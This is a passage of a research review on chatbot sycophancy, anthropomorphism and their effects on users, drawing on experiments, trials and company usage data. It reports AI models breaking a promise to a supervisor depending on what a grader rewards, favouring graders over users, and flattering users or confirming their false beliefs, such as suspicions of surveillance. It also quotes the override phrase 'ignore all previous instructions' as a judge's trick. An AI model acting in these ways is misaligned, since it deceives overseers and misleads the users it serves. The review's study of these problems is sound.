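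Another experiment tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete its task. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time, close to its rate before it had read any documents. When they described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished, it broke its promise 9% of the time. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint's honesty thus depended much more on the grader's described preferences than the early checkpoint's did.

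Replies that a grader scores highly are usually also good for the user, so a conversational model that has learned to score well will seem to serve the user. The problem appears only when a high-scoring reply is bad for the user, as a flattering one may be. More training on the same scores would not correct this, since the model already scores well.

The evidence does not yet extend to ordinary conversation. The study covers only one training run and tested conflicts between grader and user preferences only on coding style. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the same model might rely on a sense of what satisfies users in chat and think about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. When they checked the method on a model they had trained to please users, it wrongly showed the model slightly favouring the grader on three of four tests, though less than before that training. The rise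 across checkpoints is therefore more reliable than any single comparison between grader and user.

### Longer conversations and newer models

Most of these experiments use one or two turns, whereas a model's human-like behaviour may develop over a conversation. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an automated way to measure this behaviour. One language model plays the user in hundreds of five-turn dialogues with the model under test, across eight scenarios. Three other models label the replies for most of 13 behaviours, while first-person pronouns are simply counted. The researchers tested four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also had 1,101 people talk to a system that was either highly or minimally human-like, to check whether the measured behaviours affect how people perceive it. Simulating the user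 makes the test easy to repeat on each new model, but may not reproduce how people confide in a chatbot or test its limits.

Newer models remain sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found that every one gave users more supporting considerations than opposing ones, and on average agreed with and flattered them. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic, but there has been no significant trend since 2024. Developers report progress on their own tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" from Sonnet 4.6, although discouraging, dismissive or moralising replies became slightly more common.

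Such scores depend heavily on the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that wording the user's view as a question rather than an assertion substantially changes the measured rate of sycophancy, and that researchers seldom check AI judges against human judgements. *CheatBench* (2026) avoids judging tone by asking for a number, such as the probability that the AI bubble will burst within five years, with and without a remark that the user is about to invest in an AI company. The user's plan to invest isn't evidence about the odds, so it shouldn't change the answer. Other prompts include the opinion of a user who works in the field, which could reasonably shift the answer slightly.

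### Remedies and what they cost

Prompts alone have done little to reduce sycophancy. Shi and colleagues tried eight prompts, including one that explicitly warned against sycophancy, and even the best left GPT-4o mini sycophantic on 89% of test items and Llama on 77%. They then trained models to vary their tone, being direct about mathematics, firm with mistaken users and warm with people in distress. This raised the share of items on which Llama did not simply agree from 3.7% to 9.6%, but the model's coding score fell from 43% to 32%. In a small trial on another model, reinforcement learning that rewarded empathy increased empathy but reduced honesty and factual recall.

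Yang and colleagues instead steered three models' internal states away from sycophancy as the models replied to 20 users with misguided beliefs. On a 100-point scale, sycophancy fell from 27 to 16 in OLMo 3, with almost no loss of coherence. It fell by only 5 or 6 points in the other two models, which could be due to chance with so few prompts. The researchers did not test whether the steered models could still accept a valid correction.

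A model can easily lose the ability to change its answer for good reasons, because the simplest way to stop it giving way is to make it hold every answer more firmly, including the wrong ones. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that remedies should preserve this ability. Yao and colleagues propose three standards: a model should keep a firmly held answer when the user merely objects, trust a credible source more than a discredited one, and yield more readily when it is unsure. None of their checkpoints met all three, but each standard was met by at least one. Qwen2.5 Instruct, for instance, usually accepted a user's alternative when it was unsure, but only about a quarter of the time when it was most confident.

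## Experiments on people who talk to conversational systems

Most tests of sycophancy script the user's side of the conversation, so they can't show how an agreeable reply affects the person who reads it. To measure this, researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots, or to some other activity, and compare the results. Many of these experiments are relevant to predictions made in 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

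### ELIZA and the predictions of 2021

The worry is much older than language models. ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 imitation psychotherapist, looked for keywords in a message and put the user's own words into a stock reply. If someone typed that they were unhappy, it could ask how long they had been unhappy. The role hid the program's lack of general knowledge, because a therapist can naturally answer a question with another question. Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit simple software with human qualities.

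Weidinger and colleagues expected conversational agents built on language models to produce stronger reactions. They marked each risk as "observed" if it was already well documented, or "anticipated" if it needed further study.

| Predicted harm | How it would come about | Label in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Fluent language leads users to assume empathy, sound reasoning or a lasting identity | Anticipated |
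| Loss of privacy, manipulation | Users confide in the agent, which could also steer them | Anticipated |
| Stereotypes | A persona ties a gender or ethnicity to a role, such as a female assistant | Observed |
| Misplaced responsibility | People blame the agent and overlook its developer | None of its own (discussed under over-reliance) |

Most chatbots and voice assistants did not yet use language models, so "observed" meant observed in older products.

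These harms can occur even when people know they are talking to a machine. Weidinger and colleagues cite work by Kim and Sundar (2012) on "mindless" anthropomorphism, in which people respond more socially to a more human-like chatbot despite knowing that it isn't a person. For example, someone may thank a chatbot without believing that it has feelings. If this account is right, a notice saying "you are talking to an AI" can correct a false belief but may leave much of the social response in place.

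### Passing for a person

Whether a chat model can pass for a person depends heavily on its instructions. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), each judge messaged a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. They analysed 1,023 games, played by 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants.

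Every language model had instructions to convince the judge that it was human. Some also had the persona of a 19-year-old who likes video games, rarely writes more than a few words, leaves out full stops and doesn't try very hard to seem human. The software delayed each message to imitate the time a person takes to read and type. A 30-character answer to a 40-character question took about 11 seconds plus a random pause.

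| Games in which the judge chose the machine as the human | Undergraduates | Prolific | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Random guessing would give 50%. In both groups, GPT-4.5 with the persona seemed more human than the actual people. GPT-4o, which the researchers tested only without the persona, did no better than a program from the 1960s.

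The judges' reasons help explain this. They cited linguistic style most often, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. Judges who chose a partner as human because it didn't know something were right unusually often. People seem to have learned what a chat model sounds like, and a courteous, well-informed reply now makes a model less likely to pass as human. The persona prompt worked by making the model terse and ignorant, roughly the opposite of what preference training rewards.

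Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models, so the result shows what a well-prompted system can do but is weak evidence about typical ones. It matters most for people who don't know a machine is involved, such as scam targets. Judges who often used chatbots were no better at spotting them than other judges. Judges did best when they said something bizarre or tried a known trick such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few did so.

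### What people tell a chatbot

A chatbot's human-like manner could plausibly make people disclose more or less. It may win their trust, and people confide in those they trust. Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which people disclosed more to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. But people may instead be more open with a machine-like chatbot, because they fear judgement from other people and not from software. Alison Darcy, who founded the mental health company Woebot, has said that "when you remove the human, you remove the stigma entirely".

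A much larger experiment found that the chatbot's manner had only a small effect. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. They steered Llama 3.1 70B along a direction in its internal states that controls humour, displays of emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of personal interest. The steering strength ranged from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1.

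In the main trial, 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK census, talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised the topic (personal matters or UK policy) and whether the model could see earlier chats. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later. Most outcomes are ratings from 0 to 100, and the main comparison is between versions steered towards relationships and those steered away from them.

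Relationship-seeking versions made people only 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal information. Comfort averaged 68 across all versions, so most of it was present even with a cold chatbot. The topic mattered more. In the first week, people who discussed personal matters were 4 points more comfortable than those who discussed policy, and by the fourth week the difference was 9 points. The habit of confiding therefore seems to increase comfort more than the chatbot's warmth does. People may disclose more or less than their comfort ratings suggest, though.

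Among people whose chatbot had no access to earlier conversations, the relationship-seeking versions still seemed 13 points more personalised. This is relevant to privacy because users can evidently misjudge what a system has stored about them when it acts as if it knows them.

### Stereotypes and blame

The evidence for the one "observed" risk comes mainly from studies of products. Weidinger and colleagues describe a study that examined five voice assistants on the South Korean market and found that all of them had female voices and described themselves as beautiful. A persona can also suggest ethnicity through a name or a way of speaking. These studies show which personas companies chose to present. Measuring the effect on users would require randomly assigning personas to them and then testing how they treat women or ethnic minorities.

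Weidinger and colleagues also distinguish between an agent that introduces a stereotype and one that agrees with a stereotype the user introduces. Such agreement is a form of sycophancy, so preference training could make it worse even if developers give the agent no gender.

The prediction about responsibility depends on people blaming a machine when they see a mind in it. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, cite a study of automated vehicles in which people who attributed a more sophisticated mind to the vehicle blamed it less for hitting a pedestrian. Cars differ from chatbots, and whether people blame the manufacturer instead matters more for accountability. Still, the result shows that seeing a mind in a machine does not always lead people to hold it responsible.

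### Advice that takes the user's side

The clearest evidence that a chatbot's replies can change people's judgement comes from experiments on sycophantic advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 chat models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

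The researchers then ran three experiments with US volunteers. In two of them, people imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people described a real conflict from their past and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. All participants rated how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends, on scales from 1 to 7.

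| Supportive minus critical reply | People | Being in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, "AI" or "human" label | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect was smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had firm opinions. It was still half a point on a seven-point scale, which is notable after one short conversation. When people wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one. The supportive replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

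However, it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from flattery. According to a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". There was no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap could come from the criticism making people feel guiltier. The researchers say that a neutral condition is hard to design because people often read neutral replies as approval. In the live experiment, they also asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, and nobody had established who was at fault, so some of the people who declined to apologise may have done nothing wrong.

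The other two factors in the table, tone and label, are more informative about anthropomorphism. Neither a warm, informal tone nor the label had a detectable effect on people's judgement of the conflict. People who thought that a human had written the reply did trust it more, by about one point on a scale of moral trust, which asked whether the adviser seemed honest and well-meaning. So people trusted the AI less but were influenced by it about as much, which suggests that labelling advice as AI-generated is a weak protection.

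People rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher in quality than the critical ones, and in the experiment about their own conflicts they were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. The covariance theorem predicts that preference training on such ratings would teach a model to take the user's side more often.

### Loneliness and wellbeing

Randomised trials have so far given little support to the common marketing claim that companion chatbots relieve loneliness, or to critics' fear that they will make it worse.

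*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI with 981 people. The researchers assigned each person to use a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

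People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they used. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this could mean that heavy use is harmful or that people who are struggling turn to the chatbot more. 404 Media describes a year-long study of more than 2,000 people that found a similar link between chatbot use and loneliness, but that correlation can't separate the two explanations on its own either. The MIT and OpenAI trial also compared chatbots only with one another, so it could not have detected a benefit or harm that all of them shared.

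Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in social health or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

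Replika users who most wanted company tended to see the chatbot as more human-like, and those who saw it as more human-like reported a larger effect on their relationships with family and friends. The measure ignored the direction of this effect, so a rating of 6 out of 7 (helpful) and a rating of 2 (harmful) both counted as two points from neutral. The result therefore shows only that anthropomorphism goes with a stronger perceived effect, not that it is bad for people. Because the researchers did not vary how human-like Replika seemed, they also can't rule out that people who are generally more impressionable gave higher ratings on both scales.

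A trial with students suggests that a chatbot is a poor substitute for company that someone could otherwise have. For *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) designed a chatbot called Sam based on research into what makes relationships supportive. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with Sam or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. But the researchers supplied the fellow student. Many lonely people have nobody to text, so for them it is fairer to compare the chatbot with the journal.

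PsyPost summarises a study which found that interacting with Replika can alleviate loneliness. Guingrich and Graziano found no such benefit from the same app, but their study lasted three weeks, which may be too short for one to appear. Longer studies can overstate the benefit if people who get nothing from an app stop using it and stop answering surveys.

Kirk and colleagues report the most precise null result. After a month, average emotional health was the same among people who used relationship-seeking chatbots and those who used relationship-avoiding ones, and the confidence interval excludes a difference of more than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. For loneliness and social connection, the estimate was 0.04 in favour of the relationship-seeking chatbots, which is also compatible with no effect.

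People who discussed personal matters with a chatbot every day ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who discussed policy issues such as housing or taxes. But they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, so confiding in a chatbot probably did no harm. Those who discussed policy were a little better off than the one-conversation group, which suggests that their conversations helped. The comparison with the one-conversation group is weaker evidence because it was between separate trials, and people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other.

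### Growing attached while enjoying it less

Kirk and colleagues designed their trial to test whether people could come to want a chatbot more while liking it less. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish wanting from liking because someone can crave an experience that no longer gives much pleasure.

On the first day, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging than before and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. A developer who collected preference data from single conversations would therefore overestimate the lasting appeal of a relationship-seeking manner nearly threefold.

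Attachment, by contrast, increased over the month. Each week, people rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Their sadness was 6 points higher with relationship-seeking versions, and most of the increase came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access. Their interest in future AI companionship also rose by about 6 points. Over the same weeks, they came to feel less understood by the chatbot.

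At the end of the month, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds were about twice as high as after a single conversation, which implies a rate of roughly 28% in the single-conversation trial. Some of these goodbyes were probably the politeness that mindless anthropomorphism predicts, since people also said goodbye to a chatbot they had talked to only once. The increase suggests that something more than politeness developed over the month.

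Kirk and colleagues also sorted people into four groups by whether their liking for the chatbot and their wanting to use it had gone up or down. About 23% liked it less but wanted it more, which the researchers call a sign of dependency. If both trends were pure noise, about a quarter of people would fall into each group, so the 23% figure is weak evidence on its own. Comparing the versions gives better evidence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more showed the pattern, which would fit a rise from about 21% to 25%. When people also discussed personal matters, there was one more for every 11.

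Attachment, engagement and interest in future companionship all peaked at a relationship-seeking strength of about 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had become steadily more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to a strength of 0.28. If the trend continued, ordinary assistants would move towards the point of greatest attachment without anyone intending it.

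A month of conversation with the relationship-seeking versions also made AI seem more conscious to people, by 11 points, and raised their belief that it really is conscious by 5 points, although most still thought it wasn't. One conversation had no detectable effect on that belief. People may therefore begin with mindless anthropomorphism, responding socially without believing anything unusual, and some may later adjust their beliefs to match how they have been responding.

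### Is a human-like manner the harm?

Weidinger and colleagues treated a human-like appearance as a source of risk in itself. One could reply that conversation is an easy way to use a computer, that a kind tone does no harm, and that adults can enjoy a friendly manner without being deceived. The experiments suggest that the two views are partly about different things, because "human-like" covers tone, claims about feelings, efforts to build a relationship and outright impersonation.

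The case against a warm tone is the weakest. Cheng and colleagues found that changing only the tone of advice did not affect people's judgement, whereas changing the advice itself had a large effect. Making a sycophantic chatbot sound colder would therefore probably not fix anything. But training a model to change its tone may also change what it says. When researchers trained models for warmth, the models made more mistakes, though some of the increase came from the fine-tuning itself.

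Sounding like a machine carries risks too. In the experiment with "AI" and "human" labels, sycophantic advice affected people more if they thought the adviser was objective, and people often think software is more objective than it is. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 16% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% for the other versions.

The case against efforts to build a relationship is stronger. These efforts made people more attached and more inclined to believe in AI consciousness. They also lifted people's mood slightly after each conversation, but that effect faded over the month, and people got no extra help. Attachment is not obviously harmful if wellbeing doesn't measurably fall, and people are attached to many things that don't benefit them. It becomes harmful if the chatbot takes time from friends or sleep, or if the company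 later changes or withdraws it. Kirk and colleagues changed humour, displays of emotion and claims of lived experience together, so their results don't show which of these a developer should remove first. Claims of lived experience are the easiest to give up, since they are false and the chatbot can be just as useful without them.

### What paid volunteers can't reveal

Most of these trials paid participants to talk to a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano's volunteers earned $110 for the full three weeks. Payment keeps people in the study and makes the groups comparable, but it also removes the choice to open the app again, which would reveal dependence. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for four hours a night has little in common with a volunteer who does ten minutes on weekdays, and researchers could not ethically assign anyone to four hours a night.

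The trials also rightly protect their participants. Cheng and colleagues asked for low-stakes conflicts to avoid distress, and Kirk and colleagues monitored participants' welfare throughout. A chatbot that is harmless under those conditions might still harm someone in crisis at home whose welfare nobody is monitoring.

Averages can also hide rare harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000 each month, a month-long trial with 2,028 people would have about an 82% chance of including no such case, while a service with 100 million users would harm 10,000 people in the same month. Chatbots could therefore have caused the deaths that led to lawsuits even if every trial so far has measured the average effect correctly, and no trial of a practical size could settle whether they did.

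## Usage records and surveys from deployed chatbots

Companies that run chatbots have records of hundreds of millions of users, so they can count events that are too rare for a trial to detect. They can also see what happens when they change a model that people already use. But people chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot, so companies can rarely tell from the records whether the chatbot caused an event.

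### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI changed the rewards it used to train GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. This is the best-documented case of a change in training objective altering the behaviour of a chatbot in public use.

OpenAI began releasing an update to ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday, staff changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

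OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose correcting the user scores 1 point higher than agreeing on the primary signal, but 2 points lower on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total reward, correcting still scores 0.4 points higher overall. At 40%, agreeing scores 0.2 points higher, so training now favours agreement even though the scores on each signal are the same.

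The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the behaviour, but it doesn't show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested that signal's effect directly.

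OpenAI's two accounts also differ slightly on the role of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, but mentions the ratings as something OpenAI's models already learned from. The later account describes them as an additional reward signal in this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way.

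### Why testing did not stop the release

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and personality, safety tests, hands-on trials by staff and an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

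The A/B test was a poor check on this change. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new training also used as a reward signal, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on the test even if its advice had not improved. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues also preferred replies that took their side.

OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to block a launch, even when A/B test results are good. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

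### When OpenAI withdrew the model

The April version of GPT-4o lasted only a few days, so the users who later campaigned to keep the model had grown used to other versions of it. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to it. After protests under the hashtag #keep4o, the company restored GPT-4o within days for paying users, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

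*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One person called it a partner in their creative business. Another wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) expressed similar attachment, saying that the old model had felt "like a friend of my heart" and that they had cried all morning.

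*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the protest was a grief reaction rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. Lai's counts support this only in part, since many people's complaints concerned their work or the loss of choice. The September 2025 changes added another grievance. According to Wu, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could move sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, even if the user had selected another.

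Hashtag posts show that some people were strongly attached, but not how many. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. Wu's larger collection of 61,846 posts has the same limitation.

OpenAI (2026) reported in its retirement notice that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) calculated that this was about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. The daily user estimate may be low, because OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users that February in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If most free users could not choose GPT-4o, the 0.1% figure also understates its popularity among people who could.

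### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress or unusual attachment.

| Sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

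The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. The Australian Psychological Society gives a figure of 1.2 million people for suicidal planning or intent, which is 0.15% of those users, and 560,000 for possible psychosis or mania.

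Such small percentages are sensitive to errors in the software that detects these signs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the detector finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people. About 240,000 of those would be false alarms, and the detector would miss 80,000 people who did show signs. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough real cases.

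Even perfect detection would not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. In any group of 800 million people, some will be in crisis in a given week, and some of them may open ChatGPT for that reason. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need the rate of crises among similar people who don't use it, or among the same people before they started. OpenAI published neither. The figures are more useful for estimating how many vulnerable people a chatbot has to answer well.

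OpenAI reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies in these areas by 65–80%. On hard test conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, its automated grader rated 92% of the new version's replies as satisfactory, compared with 27% for the August version. However, OpenAI wrote the standard, trained the model to meet it and built the grader.

Clinicians' ratings are a better check, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians too. The clinicians found 39–52% fewer undesirable replies than with GPT-4o. They agreed with one another on 71–77% of judgements, so even experts often disagree about what a good reply is.

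### Emotional conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examines about 4.5 million conversations with Claude. Researchers used Clio, a tool in which language models sort and summarise conversations so that staff need not read them. They removed requests to write stories and other content, then looked for conversations in which people sought advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or romantic or sexual roleplay for emotional or psychological reasons. These made up 2.9% of the total, with companionship and roleplay together making up less than 0.5%.

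The share of users who have emotional conversations could be much larger than 2.9%, the share of conversations that are emotional. If each user has 30 conversations and the emotional ones are spread at random, about 59% of users have at least one. The figure falls to 2.9% if a small group of users has all the emotional conversations and no other kind. Anthropic did not analyse individual users, so it is not possible to tell from the study which case is closer to the truth or whether any particular user depends on Claude.

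Claude resisted or challenged something the user said in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations. Users' language usually became slightly more positive by the end. Anthropic finds this reassuring, but people often begin by describing a problem, so their tone might improve even if the conversation did not help. The study also left out delusions and extreme use, which are among the main concerns about chatbots.

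These rates probably don't apply to companion apps, because Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay, and people who want it can use other apps.

### Conversations that may weaken a user's judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for more serious problems in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers asked whether a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" rather than disempowerment because a transcript seldom shows what happened to the user afterwards.

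One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic illustrates the scale with a user who fears they have a rare disease because of common symptoms. The rating is "none" if Claude says that many conditions share those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, and "severe" if it confirms without caveats that the user has the disease.

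Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, compared with about 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by validating what they already thought. In some long conversations, it answered suspicions of surveillance with words like "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches or coincidences as proof of a conspiracy. Users usually asked for this validation and built on it. In other conversations, users asked Claude to write messages to partners or relatives, then sent what it wrote. Some came back and expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me".

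About 0.048% of all conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. The true rates may be higher, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude. The classifier could also have mistaken an existing delusion for one that Claude encouraged.

Sharma and colleagues compared the classifier with human raters and found that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on the severe ones, which matter most here. The rates are therefore best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

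In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from changes in the models, in what people talked about or in who chose to leave a rating.

### What the thumbs ratings favour

The same rated conversations help explain the GPT-4o episode. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, but it remained high when they had adopted a false belief, because people can't mark down a reply for misleading them while they still believe it.

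A reward based on thumbs ratings would therefore tend to encourage some misleading replies. This fits OpenAI's explanation, although the evidence comes from another company's users. Those users also rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply to the same message.

A reward model does not necessarily share this bias. The researchers took 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected among them using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Stronger selection barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. Training on this broader standard had apparently removed most of the preference for such replies, but had not created a preference against them.

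Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an attempt to push training in the opposite direction. Researchers started with a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and found that in 6% of these the user asked what to do in their personal life. This figure is not comparable with the 2.9% from 2025, because it includes career and money questions that need not be emotional.

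An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude often agreed that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. It was sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back (18%) as when they didn't (9%).

Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships for training. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. To test the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, researchers had it continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. It was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and less sycophantic on other topics too.

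The two models differed in many other ways, so Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement. The grader was another copy of Claude, and its standards for good advice may partly overlap with those of the tested model.

### Surveys and answers about elections

Company logs cover the users of one product, while a population survey can also include people who use other chatbots or none. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of US adults said they used chatbots. Of those users, 42%, or about a fifth of all adults, said they used them to search for information.

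An October 2026 AP-NORC poll found that many people were uneasy about AI. Eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Even so, 21% said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the November midterm elections.

A test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which McQue covered for NPR, suggests that some caution is justified. Seven chatbots answered questions about voting logistics in October 2026, and 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable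 results on the website.

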